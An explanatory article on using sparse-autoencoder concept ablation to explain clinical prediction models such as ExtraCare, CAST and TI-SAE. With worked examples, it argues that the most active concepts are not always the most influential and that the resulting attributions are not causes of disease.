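# Explaining clinical predictions by removing latent concepts, and why the results are not causes of disease

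## Clinical models, latent concepts and what ablation means

A clinical prediction model uses part of a patient's medical record to estimate the probability of a later event, such as death within 30 days or a particular diagnosis at the next visit. Many recent models are neural networks, which turn the record into a probability through arithmetic on long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a clinician. Concept ablation is one way to explain a prediction. Researchers split the network's internal numbers into components that they hope correspond to clinical ideas (kidney failure, say, or anxiety), remove one component, run the rest of the network again, and record how much the predicted probability changes.

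Three preprints from 2026 use this idea or a similar one. ExtraCare works on diagnosis codes, CAST on discharge notes and TI-SAE on intensive-care measurements.

### From a record to a probability

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman has just gone home after a hospital stay with acute kidney failure. She spent part of the stay in intensive care. Her record contains a list of diagnosis codes, a long discharge note, and thousands of blood test results and monitor readings.

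*Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes ExtraCare, a model that uses only diagnosis codes. These come from ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which gives every diagnosis a short code, such as I10 for high blood pressure, N17.9 for acute kidney failure and F41.1 for generalized anxiety disorder. The network looks up a learned list of numbers for each code and adds the lists together within each visit. It then passes the sums through a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which combines information across visits. The result is a vector, or list, of 128 numbers that serves as the model's internal representation of the patient. The prediction head, a single final layer, turns this vector into a probability for each diagnosis code at the patient's next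 visit. These probabilities need not add up to one, because a patient can receive several diagnoses at once. A second version of the model outputs only the probability of heart failure.

CAST, which Mu and Chen describe in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026), takes a discharge note as input. The system first splits the note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical note has about 5,000 tokens, more than the underlying language models can process at once, so the system works through it in overlapping chunks. The network gives each token a vector and revises it layer by layer based on the surrounding text. The system then averages the token vectors within each chunk, combines the chunks into one vector for the document, and feeds that vector to a head that scores the risk of death within 30 days of leaving hospital.

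*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses measurements from 48 hours in intensive care. Each measurement enters the network as a time, a variable and a value, such as hour 14, creatinine, 2.9. One of the two datasets has 135 variables and the other has 132. The network turns each measurement into a vector and pools these vectors into a patient vector. The head converts the patient vector into a probability of death in hospital, of readmission within 30 days, or of a stay longer than a week. Yeo and colleagues attach TI-SAE to five such networks to interpret them, and it makes no predictions itself.

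Just before the probability, a head of this sort computes a score called the logit, which can be any number from minus to plus infinity. It equals the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit = ln(p / (1 − p)), and going back, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

In Mu and Chen's data, about 1,830 of 49,832 discharges were followed by death within 30 days, a probability of 3.7%. The odds are roughly 1 to 26, and the logit is −3.27. Mu and Chen measure a concept's effect on the logit rather than the probability because the curve linking the two is almost flat at probabilities near 0 and 1, so the gradients their method depends on nearly vanish there.

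### Why single neurons are hard to read

Usually, no single one of the 128 numbers represents kidney failure. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for medical readers, gives the standard explanation, which is that networks spread a concept such as "heart failure" over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This is called superposition.

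A toy case makes it concrete. Suppose a network has only two internal numbers and needs to keep track of three conditions. It can give each condition its own direction in the plane:

- high blood pressure: (0, 1)
- kidney failure: (−0.87, −0.5)
- anxiety: (0.87, −0.5)

A patient's vector is the sum of the directions for the conditions she has. All three directions now use the second number, so a value of −0.5 there could, taken alone, mean kidney failure or anxiety. The arrangement works tolerably as long as patients rarely have all three conditions at once, because a patient who does gets (0, 0), the same vector as a patient with none.

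### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to undo this packing. It rewrites the internal vector as a longer list in which only a few entries differ from zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Each entry is a latent, or latent concept, and its value for a given patient or word is its activation. Hu and colleagues use 256 latents for their 128 numbers and write the two steps as

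s = ReLU(Wv)

v̂ = Wᵀs

Here v is the patient vector and W is a table of learned weights with one row per latent. The encoder (first line) measures how far v points along each row, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. This gives s, the list of activations. The decoder (second line) multiplies each latent's row by its activation and adds the results to give v̂, the rebuilt vector. A latent's row is therefore also its decoder direction, the direction it contributes to v̂. The reconstruction error, v − v̂, is the part of v that the SAE fails to rebuild.

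In the toy network, let the three rows of W be the three directions above. For a patient with high blood pressure only, v is (0, 1), the activations are 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns (0, 1) exactly. For a patient with high blood pressure and anxiety, v is (0.87, 0.5). The SAE activates the right two latents, but at 0.5 instead of 1, so the decoder returns (0.43, 0.25), which is half of v. This happens because the two directions point partly against each other, so each condition lowers the other's activation.

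Hu and colleagues use the same weights in the encoder and the decoder. More often the two sets are separate, and each step also adds a learned constant, called a bias. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, uses this common form, with the encoder a = σ(W_enc r + b_enc), where σ is the activation function, and the decoder r̂ = W_dec a + b_dec. Separate weights let an SAE detect a concept along one direction and write it back along another, and a bias lets it ignore weak overlaps.

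Training adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible. In its basic form the loss has two parts:

loss = ‖v − v̂‖² + γ‖s‖₁

The first part of the loss is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant γ, which sets how strongly the loss penalizes them. Without the second part, nothing would limit the number of latents the SAE switches on, while a very large γ would make it switch on none. For the second toy patient, at γ = 0.1, the loss is 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.35.

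ExtraCare uses a different loss, which can affect its explanations. Hu and colleagues measure the error through a matrix M = WᵀW, which adds up how much the error overlaps with each latent's direction. If part of the patient vector lies in a direction that no latent overlaps with, the loss doesn't penalise losing it. With twice as many latents as numbers in the patient vector, there may be no such directions, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they can occur. They also train the SAE together with the predictor, so the patient vector itself can change to become easier for the latents to reconstruct. Mu and Chen, like Yeo and colleagues, fit their SAE to a network whose weights stay fixed.

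Other methods also keep the list sparse. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input (Mu and Chen keep 64 out of 8,192 for each token). BatchTopK keeps an average of k per input across a batch, so a complicated input can keep more than k. A Matryoshka SAE nests small dictionaries of broad concepts inside larger, more detailed ones. TI-SAE, by Yeo and colleagues, also builds clinical structure into the latents. Each of its 1,280 latents has a short list of variables and up to four time windows, so one might represent creatinine and potassium rising together on the second day.

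Nothing in these losses is specific to medicine. Researchers hope that a short list that rebuilds the vector well will also be a list of clinical ideas, but a good rebuild alone is weak evidence for that. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the vectors of a medical imaging network and on those of an untrained copy with random weights. The best SAEs accounted for up to 91.5% of the variation in the random network's vectors, against 94.1% for the trained network's. But when the latents were used to recognize anatomy, those from the random network scored between 0.61 and 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The trained network's own vectors scored 0.91, and the best set of latents kept about 90% of that score.

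What a latent responds to also depends on where in the network the SAE is placed. Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, trained TopK SAEs at ten points in a network for health records. At the earliest layer, 45.7% of latents responded to a single kind of token. These are little more than detectors for one entry in the record, so "concept" overstates what they represent. By layer 6, only 0.5% of latents were this specific, and a latent there covered around 30 kinds of token from several clinical categories. Interpreting such a latent requires working out what those kinds of token have in common.

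### Removing a concept

Concept ablation means replacing one latent's activation, usually with zero, and running the rest of the model again. For latent k, Hu and colleagues write the altered list as s − s_k e_k, where e_k is a list with a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere, so the other activations stay the same. For the toy patient with high blood pressure and anxiety, ablating the anxiety latent changes the activations from (0.5, 0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0, 0) and the rebuilt vector from (0.43, 0.25) to (0, 0.5). The prediction head would then produce a new probability from this vector. The probability change is the probability before ablation minus the probability after it. An explanation that assigns this number to the concept is an attribution.

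An ablation study in machine learning differs from removing a concept to explain a prediction. Researchers remove part of their method, train the model again, and measure how much accuracy drops. Hu and colleagues do both in one paper. Among other things, their ablation study removes the reconstruction loss and a related loss, which lowers the model's score for predicting diagnoses on one dataset from 68.6 to 64.9. This shows that the two losses are useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain why one patient's predicted risk is high. The terms overlap in Mu and Chen's paper, which also uses "concept ablation" for blocking whole groups of latents during training and comparing the accuracy of the resulting models.

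### Concepts by example, and concepts by discovery

Researchers were explaining health-record models through concepts before they used SAEs to do it. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted a computer vision method, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To test whether an image classifier relies on stripes, a TCAV user collects pictures with and without stripes. Mincu and colleagues used hospital admissions instead of pictures. Their network predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, and one of their concepts was "nephrotoxicity", kidney damage from a drug. The examples of this concept were patients with normal kidneys who received an anti-inflammatory painkiller and then developed kidney injury. The controls had developed kidney injury without receiving the drug beforehand, and the researchers matched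 the two groups on age, sex, length of stay and a few other features.

A simple linear classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart from the network's internal vectors, and the direction that separates them becomes the concept's vector. Mincu and colleagues use this vector to test whether the concept is present, meaning that the patient's internal vector is moving in that direction. They also test whether the concept influences the prediction, meaning that a small push in that direction would change the output. They keep the tests separate because a network can encode that a patient took a painkiller without using that information. On synthetic data, where they had decided which concept drove which label, the influence score stayed close to zero for the irrelevant concept and rose for the relevant one.

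With this approach, the concept has a meaning before anyone examines the network, because somebody chose the examples. But it can only find what somebody thought to look for. An SAE reverses the order. Yeo and colleagues stress that their concepts come from the data and that names are added afterwards, as a check on a latent rather than part of its definition. Mu and Chen get their names from a language model, which is given the ten passages that activate a latent most strongly and writes a description. They could match about half of their latents to an ICD-10 code. An SAE can therefore find a concept nobody asked about, including an embarrassing one such as the formatting of the note, but whether the name fits is an open question for every latent.

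For their painkiller concept, Mincu and colleagues picked patients who received the drug and then developed kidney injury. They caution that they had no information on whether the drug had caused the injury, and the same caution applies to discovered concepts.

Suppose that ablating a latent labelled "acute kidney failure" lowers the 71-year-old's predicted risk of death from 12% to 8%. A reader could take this result as any of three causal claims. A claim about the model is that changing something inside it, here the latent's activation, changes its output. A claim about the record is that changing the record, for instance by removing the code N17.9 or the sentence about her kidneys in the discharge note, would have changed the model's output. A claim about the patient is that a change in her condition or care, such as her kidneys recovering earlier, would have changed what happened to her.

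## How a prediction is attributed by removing one concept at a time

Concept ablation began outside medicine. Researchers used it in 2023 to check what a small language model had learned, and in 2024 to explain why software assigns a particular billing code to a hospital note. ExtraCare borrows the procedure from this work but makes a few changes that affect how readers should interpret its results.

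### From Arabic script to diagnosis codes

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, which was small enough to study closely. The dictionary they examined most had 4,096 latents. An SAE learns only from a network's internal vectors, so a latent might capture a pattern in the text that the network never uses. The researchers ablated latents to check for this. If removing a latent changes the output in a way that fits the text the latent responds to, that is good evidence that the network uses it.

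Their first example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. To ablate it, Bricken and colleagues run a passage through the network up to the layer where the SAE sits, compute the activations, and replace each token's vector x with

x − f_k d_k

Here f_k is the latent's activation on that token and d_k is its decoder direction. Everything else in the vector stays, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Running the rest of the network on the edited vector then shows how much the log-likelihood of each token (the logarithm of the probability the network gave it) changes. In one short passage, removing the latent made all the Arabic tokens less likely and the full stop more likely. The display marks decreases and increases in different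 colors, so a reader can see which tokens the latent had made more likely and which it had made less likely.

The changes were also larger where the latent was more active. This is almost unavoidable in a one-layer network, because a latent's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they have no conclusive argument that the same holds in deeper networks.

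Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, applied the method to medical coding, the task of assigning ICD codes to a clinical note for billing and reporting. Predictions from coding models are commonly explained with label attention, a mechanism that scores how relevant each token is to each code and highlights the highest-scoring tokens. Some of these tokens look absurd, such as "and" for code 998.59, postoperative wound infection. Wu and colleagues suspected that the vector for "and" also carried medical meaning, hidden by superposition. They trained SAEs with 6,144 latents on the token vectors of a coding model, using 38,427 hospital notes, and found that a latent for failed wound healing was active on that "and".

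To link latents to codes, they ablated each active latent with the same subtraction and recomputed the probability of every code:

δ = p(x) − p(x̃)

where x̃ is the altered vector. This is the probability change with its sign kept, so δ is positive when the code becomes less likely. For each latent, Wu and colleagues then recorded the codes with the largest drops, alongside the words that activate the latent most. They checked this dictionary on 12,891 uninformative words, such as "and", that label attention had highlighted. In 91% of cases, the code in question was among the top ten codes of the word's most active latents. Random directions in place of latents managed 37%, and single neurons 61%.

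A second test measured how specifically an ablation affects its target code. Wu and colleagues divided the drop for the most likely code by the total change across all other codes, so a higher ratio means the other codes changed less relative to that drop.

| What they removed | Drop in the likeliest code | Total change in other codes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, on highlighted words only | 0.837 | 2.568 | 0.326 |
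| Highlighted words as a whole | 0.834 | 2.640 | 0.316 |
| Latents, on all words | 0.878 | 183.530 | 0.005 |

Removing latents worked only slightly better than removing whole words. Nearly all of the precision came from using label attention to select where to ablate. The SAE contributes more by showing how the model represented a highlighted word, a role that the 91% result supports better.

Wu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, raising one latent at a time to a very high activation on an otherwise blank input. With 928 latents, they could raise the probability of 3,449 codes by at least 0.5. They take this as a sign that latents represent broader ideas than single codes, so one latent should affect a family of related diagnoses.

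### What ExtraCare is for

Hu and colleagues took the method from coding models, which label existing notes, and applied it to forecasting the codes for a future visit. Their paper started as a preprint, and the International Conference on Machine Learning now lists it as a poster for 2026.

ExtraCare was designed for domain adaptation. A model trained on data from one group of hospitals often predicts less well at another because patients, equipment and coding habits differ, and domain adaptation is meant to limit that drop in performance. During training, the model receives records and later diagnoses from a source group, but only records from a target group.

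Hu and colleagues used two datasets. The first, eICU, covers intensive care at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, and 9,408 patients remained after filtering. An appendix gives hospitals in the Midwest as the target, while the main text also includes those in the West. The second, OCHIN, comes from a network of community clinics and other facilities across more than 40 states. It contributed 199,703 patients from 2012 to 2023, with the last two years as the target. The two populations have little in common. The most frequent code in eICU is for acute respiratory failure, while in OCHIN it is for high blood pressure, followed by two anxiety codes.

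On OCHIN, a transformer trained only on the earlier years scored 63.8 out of 100 at predicting the next visit's diagnoses in the later years. ExtraCare scored 74.1. A transformer trained on diagnoses from the later years, which a hospital adopting a model wouldn't have, scored 76.1. ExtraCare's gain over the first transformer is large but probably slightly overstated, because Hu and colleagues report keeping the version of the model that scored best on the test data.

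To adapt the model, they train it to give source and target patients similar vectors, and then separate out whatever still distinguishes the two groups. They scale the rebuilt vector v̂ by the factor α that brings it closest to the patient vector v (measuring closeness through their matrix M), and keep the remainder:

z = v − αv̂

For the toy patient with high blood pressure and anxiety, v̂ was exactly half of v, so α would be 2 and nothing would remain. For a real patient something usually remains, and a second classifier learns to predict from z whether the patient belongs to the source or the target. When Hu and colleagues remove a latent, they can therefore check how both the diagnosis probabilities and the source-or-target prediction change.

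### From a patient's activations to a list of diagnoses

For one patient, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Compute the patient vector v and, from it, the list s of 256 activations.
2. Pick the three latents with the largest activations.
3. Set one of the three to zero.
4. Run the prediction head on the result to get a new probability for every diagnosis code.
5. For each code c, take the absolute difference between the old and the new probability: Δprob(c) = |p(c) − p̃(c)|.
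6. Keep the codes for which Δprob is above 0.05.

Hu and colleagues repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other two latents, restoring the previous one each time, to get a short list of diagnoses for each of the three latents. They report that removing a latent typically moves only a few codes past the threshold and barely affects the rest.

ExtraCare departs from the earlier work in two of these steps. It ablates at most three latents, whereas Wu and colleagues ablated every active one. Computing time can hardly be the reason, because only the final layer has to run again, and Hu and colleagues give no other reason. In step 5, ExtraCare also drops the sign, which both earlier papers kept.

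As written, the formula in step 4 feeds the 256 activations to the prediction head, but the head that makes ExtraCare's predictions takes the 128 numbers of v. Hu and colleagues most likely rebuild a patient vector from the altered list first. If so, both probabilities in step 5 come from rebuilt vectors, and reconstruction error can make the "before" value differ from the probability a clinician would see. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by subtracting from the original vector.

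On either reading, the arithmetic of a single ablation is simple. The head is one layer, so the logit for each code is a constant plus a weighted sum of the numbers it receives. If those numbers come from the decoder, the logit for code c is

logit_c = b_c + Σ_k (u_c · w_k) s_k

where b_c is a constant, u_c is the head's list of weights for code c, and w_k is latent k's decoder direction. The product u_c · w_k measures how far the latent's direction agrees with the direction that raises the logit for that code. It acts as a fixed weight for the pair of latent and code, the same for every patient. What varies between patients is the activation s_k. Setting s_k to zero removes one term from the sum and leaves the others alone.

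### An example with four concepts

Suppose a patient has four active concepts, and consider a single diagnosis. The constant is −1.5, and the activations and weights are as follows.

| Concept | Activation | Weight for this diagnosis | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.05 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3.0 | +1.5 |

The logit is −1.5 + 0.2 + 1.2 − 0.6 + 1.5 = 0.8, and the predicted probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)) = 0.690.

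ExtraCare's rule selects concepts 1, 2 and 3 because they have the three largest activations, so it never tests concept 4. Removing concept 1 lowers the logit by 0.2 to 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.646. The same calculation applies to concepts 2 and 3.

| Concept removed | New logit | New probability | Signed change (before − after) | Δprob | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.646 | +0.044 | 0.044 | No |
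| 2 | −0.4 | 0.401 | +0.289 | 0.289 | Yes |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.802 | −0.112 | 0.112 | Yes |

Concept 1 is twice as active as any other concept, but it falls below the threshold because its weight for this diagnosis is close to zero. It could have a large weight for another code and pass the threshold there, so the procedure recomputes every code.

Concepts 2 and 3 both pass, but they have opposite effects on the prediction. Removing concept 2 lowers the predicted probability of the diagnosis, while removing concept 3 raises it from 69% to 80%. On a chart of Δprob, they look like a stronger and a weaker version of the same effect. A clinician who read the chart as a list of reasons for the prediction would mistake concept 3 for evidence for the diagnosis, when it lowers the model's predicted probability. Wu and colleagues rank concepts by the largest drops in probability, which would put concept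 3 last of the three.

### Sorting the diagnoses into four groups

For domain adaptation, it also matters whether a latent's effect is likely to hold at another hospital. Hu and colleagues therefore sort the codes attached to each latent into four groups, based on label impact and domain sensitivity. Label impact is high if Δprob is above 0.05 and low otherwise. Domain sensitivity is high if the code seems tied to differences between the source and the target.

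| | Low domain sensitivity | High domain sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **High label impact** | Evidence that should carry over to the new setting | Evidence that matters to the prediction but may shift between settings, so it needs checking |
| **Low label impact** | Little relevance to either | A sign that the two populations differ, with little effect on the prediction |

The horizontal split is less well defined than the vertical one. In the main text, Hu and colleagues describe domain sensitivity as a probability change above 0.05, the same threshold as for label impact. In an appendix, they say that the size of the domain changes can be unstable, so they ranked the codes instead. For each latent, the five codes with the highest domain impact count as sensitive and the five with the lowest as insensitive. This ranking gives every latent five sensitive codes, even if its effects hardly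 differ between the two settings.

It is also unclear what the domain sensitivity rankings rank. Removing a latent changes v̂, and through it the remainder z, so it can change the classifier's prediction of the patient's origin. This gives one number for the whole latent. Hu and colleagues give no formula for turning it into the separate number for each diagnosis that the four groups require. In the case study, a code's label impact has an exact definition, but its domain sensitivity is closer to a qualitative annotation.

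The same diagnosis can appear in more than one group because each entry describes a pair of latent and code. For example, F41.9, unspecified anxiety disorder, is stable evidence under one latent and sensitive to the setting under another. The groups therefore don't show whether anxiety in general is safe to use as evidence in a new clinic.

### The anxiety and depression latent

The case study follows two randomly chosen patients, whose ICD-10 codes suggest that they come from OCHIN. For the first patient, the main text and its figure list the three most active latents as 237, 149 and 5, but the appendix that interprets them lists 227, 149 and 5. Both places link the first latent to the same two diagnoses, so 237 and 227 are almost certainly the same latent, misprinted in one of them.

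Removing latent 237 mainly changes the probabilities of F41.1, generalized anxiety disorder, and F33.1, a recurrent depressive disorder. Hu and colleagues call it an anxiety and depression concept and mark it as domain-sensitive. They find this clinically plausible. Anxiety and depression often occur together and persist for years, which makes them useful for predicting the next visit's codes, but how often they are recorded depends on how actively a clinic screens for them, who has access to care, and which codes the staff prefer. Latent 149 covers similar diagnoses in more detail, with two grades of recurrent depression and unspecified anxiety. It is also domain-sensitive, so latent 5 is the only stable one of the three.

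In the second patient, latents 151 and 145 count as stable, and latent 24 as domain-sensitive. Latent 24 affects codes for high blood pressure as well as psychiatric codes. Hu and colleagues attribute this mixture to patients who have both kinds of condition, which is common, but a latent that failed to separate two concepts would produce the same list.

They say explicitly that they aren't claiming clinical causality from a single latent, only trying to show that the latents yield coherent and plausible diagnoses. The case study is suggestive but thin evidence for this. It covers two patients and six latents. The codes it names most often, F41.1, F41.9, F33.1 and I10, are also four of the five most frequent in OCHIN, and a fixed threshold favors frequent codes, because a diagnosis with a predicted probability of 2% can't fall by 5 percentage points.

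The evidence for latent 237's name is also weaker than it seems, because Hu and colleagues based the name only on the predictions that change when the latent is removed. Bricken and colleagues compared the text that activates a latent with the predictions that change without it, and Wu and colleagues recorded both. The case study by Hu and colleagues doesn't report which entries in a patient's history activate latent 237, so it could respond to anxiety codes or to something that often precedes them, such as frequent visits to a particular kind of clinic. Because Δprob has no sign, the published values also don't show whether removing the latent makes an anxiety diagnosis more or less likely. Hu and colleagues write that it "contributes" to F41.1, which suggests that removing it makes the diagnosis less likely, but concept 3 in the worked example would have passed the same filter.

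## Why the most active concepts are not always the most influential

In the example with four concepts, ExtraCare's rule never tests concept 4, the least active. Yet removing it lowers the logit from 0.8 to −0.7 and the predicted probability from 0.690 to 0.332, which takes the diagnosis from likely to unlikely. That change of 0.358 is larger than the 0.289 for concept 2 and about eight times the 0.044 for concept 1, the most active. The concepts rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by activation but 4, 2, 3, 1 by size of effect, so an explanation limited to the three most active would omit the one with the largest effect.

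### What a large activation leaves out

In ExtraCare's linear head, each concept's effect on the logit is its activation times a fixed weight. Mu and Chen derive the same product for a simplified version of CAST, in which everything after the SAE is a single linear step:

A_j = z̄_j (d_j · g)

Here z̄_j is latent j's activation combined over the whole note, d_j is its decoder direction, and g is the head's weight vector for death within 30 days. If d_j is perpendicular to g, their dot product is zero and the concept has no effect, however active it is.

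A concept can easily be active without influencing the prediction, because an SAE fitted to a finished network can learn patterns that the network never uses. A discharge note contains a lot that has little to do with the risk of death, and the latents that represent this material can be very active.

Raw activations also lack a common unit. If an SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights, doubling a latent's encoder weights and bias while halving the length of its decoder direction doubles its activation but leaves the rebuilt vector unchanged. Researchers can avoid this by giving all decoder directions the same length, as Yeo and colleagues do, or by multiplying each activation by the length of its decoder direction. ExtraCare's shared weights prevent this rescaling, but its activations are still only comparable if the rows of W are about equally long.

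Activation is still useful to look at. ExtraCare predicts many diagnoses at once, and ranking by activation gives one list of concepts per patient, whereas ranking by effect gives a different list for every diagnosis. Activation also shows what the network has represented, which Mincu and colleagues tested separately from influence. An explanation could include both activation and effect, because for a linear head, the exact effects on the logits can be calculated from the fixed weights and the patient's activations.

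### Estimating every effect from one backward pass

The full CAST model isn't linear. Its SAE sits inside a transformer, and a latent affects the logit through any later layers, the averaging over tokens and the combining of chunks. A concept's influence therefore depends on the rest of the note. To measure it exactly, Mu and Chen would have to remove each of the 8,192 latents in turn and rerun the later part of the network, which would take about 62 million runs for the 7,568 notes in their test set.

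They use gradients instead. The gradient of the logit s at token t, written ∇_t s, is a list of slopes that gives how fast the logit would change if each number in that token's vector changed slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the gradients for all tokens. The attribution of latent j is then

A_j = Σ_t z_{t,j} (∇_t s · d_j)

where z_{t,j} is the latent's activation on token t. The product in brackets is the slope of the logit along the latent's decoder direction. Multiplying by the activation turns this slope into an estimate of the latent's contribution at that token, and the sum adds up the contributions over the note. Suppose a latent is active on two tokens, with activations of 2.0 and 1.0 and slopes of 0.05 and −0.02. Its attribution is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08, a small push towards death.

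After the backward pass, a single matrix multiplication gives the attributions of all latents. Mu and Chen process the whole test set in about six minutes on one graphics processor.

The formula is a first-order approximation, which assumes that the slope stays the same as the latent's activation falls from its current value to zero. This is exactly true for a linear head, but in a deeper network the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose a concept with activation a adds 3(1 − e^(−a)) to the logit, so that further activation adds less and less. At a = 2, the concept adds 2.59, and ablation would remove all of it. But the slope there is only 0.406, so the estimate is 2 × 0.406 = 0.81, less than a third of the true effect.

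To find the concepts that matter most overall, Mu and Chen average each latent's attribution over the notes in which it is active. In one of their models, a latent for palliative care averages +0.18 in log-odds, which raises the predicted odds of death by about 20%, and one for walking independently averages −0.29, which lowers them by about 25%. A latent labelled acute kidney failure averages only +0.02, which raises them by about 2%. The kidney latent could therefore be strongly active for the 71-year-old patient but have little effect on her predicted risk.

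The largest positive average effect in Mu and Chen's longer list, +0.21, is for a latent for a "soft" abdomen, a normal examination finding. The shorter list in the main text omits it. Ranking latents by effect is useful partly because it reveals odd results like this one. Mu and Chen suggest using the ranking to direct expert review to the few hundred latents that influence predictions most.

### Checking the estimate against exact ablation

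Mu and Chen compared their estimates with exact ablation on 30 randomly chosen test notes with predicted probabilities between 5% and 95%. In each note, they tested the 100 most active latents and the 100 with the largest attributions. The estimates and the exact effects had an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.976 and an average Pearson linear correlation of 0.935, where 1 is perfect agreement.

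For each note, the 100 most active latents and the 100 with the largest estimated effects came to about 180 different latents, so the two lists shared about 20. About four in five of the most active latents were therefore missing from the second list, even though activation is one of the two factors in the estimate. This is direct evidence from a clinical model that activation is a poor substitute for effect. Activation is still somewhat informative, since two random lists of 100 out of 8,192 latents would share only one or two.

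The choice of latents probably inflates the correlations. More than half of the latents tested were chosen because their estimates were large, whether positive or negative, while many of the others had much smaller estimates. With such a wide spread, a method can score well even if it ranks latents with similar effects poorly.

The pool also excludes latents that have moderate activations and small estimates. If the logit levels off as in the example above, some of these could have large true effects that the check would miss. Including 80 or so very active latents with smaller estimates partly addresses this, but a random sample of the remaining latents would have been better. The check therefore provides good evidence that a large estimate means a large effect, but weaker evidence that a small estimate means a small one. It provides no evidence about notes with predictions below 5% or above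 95%.

The estimates are less reliable for the size of an effect than for its rank. Their average relative error was 0.38. With that error, an estimated effect of 0.15 could mean a true effect of 0.11 or 0.24. Mu and Chen attribute the error to the curvature that a first-order approximation ignores, and say it has little influence on the ranking or the sign.

### Scores based on activations, tested by intervention

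*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) examines a related problem in general language models. Researchers often look for the latents behind a behavior by scoring how closely each latent's activation tracks that behavior across many prompts, and then ablate or amplify the latents they find. These "discovery scores" take the model's output into account, so they contain more relevant information than ExtraCare's rule, which is based only on how active a latent is for one patient.

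Guo and colleagues tested four models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with an SAE at one layer, on eleven tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and used 1,755 others to measure the latents' effects on the log-probability of the correct answer.

For each latent, they predicted the effect of ablation in two ways. One used a linear probe, which regresses the output on how far the last token's vector points along the latent's decoder direction. The other used a gradient estimate like CAST's. They then ablated the latent and recorded how often each prediction had the right sign, leaving out ablations that had no effect.

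| Model | Gradient estimate has the right sign | Probe has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe appears to do worse than guessing, partly because the scoring counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last token, while the ablation removes the latent from every token except the first. If a latent is never active on the last token, the probe predicts no change. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change for about a third of the selected latents, although the gradient estimate was not negligible. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects overall.

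One example from Guo and colleagues comes close to showing a very active but uninfluential concept. Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A discovery method selected 39 latents for this task. Removing the top-ranked latent hardly changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the internal vectors only a quarter as much. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

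Steering gives a better indication. It adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction instead of removing the latent. The experiment steered the candidates that the discovery method had selected, and the step was matched to each latent's maximum activation. The gradient estimate ranked the latent with the largest effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with 3 for the discovery score and 1 for the size of the probe's coefficient.

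There is also a theoretical reason for the mismatch. Ordinary prompts show how a network responds only to the combinations of activations that those prompts produce, and an intervention usually creates a combination that none of them produced. Two networks could have the same activations and outputs on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the intervention, so no score calculated only from activations and outputs can determine its effect in general. The same limit applies to a ranking by activation alone, which ignores the output. It doesn't apply to gradients, because they are calculated using the network's weights.

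Another example from Guo and colleagues shows that gradients have limits too. Suppose an internal number is 0 for half the prompts and 2 for the other half, and the output is its square divided by 4. Setting the number to zero lowers the output by 0.5 on average. The probe predicts this drop correctly, while the gradient estimate predicts a drop of 1. Guo and colleagues treat 1 as correct because they define their target as the first-order effect, but it overstates the effect of ablation. In their steering tests, the gradient estimate also broke down for most latents at five times the maximum activation. Their results support using gradients to choose which concepts to test, then actually ablating those concepts.

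### Highly active concepts in mammograms

One medical study seems to support selecting latents by activation. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on Mammo-CLIP, a network trained on mammograms paired with radiology reports. The data included about 20,000 images from 5,000 patients, with labels for masses and suspicious calcifications.

For each finding, Nakka averaged every latent's activation over all positions in the training images with the finding, and did the same for the images without it. He ranked the latents by each average and took the top k from both rankings. He then either kept only these latents, setting all others to zero, or set these to zero and kept the rest. He measured the result with the AUC, the probability that the model gives a random image with the finding a higher score than a random image without it.

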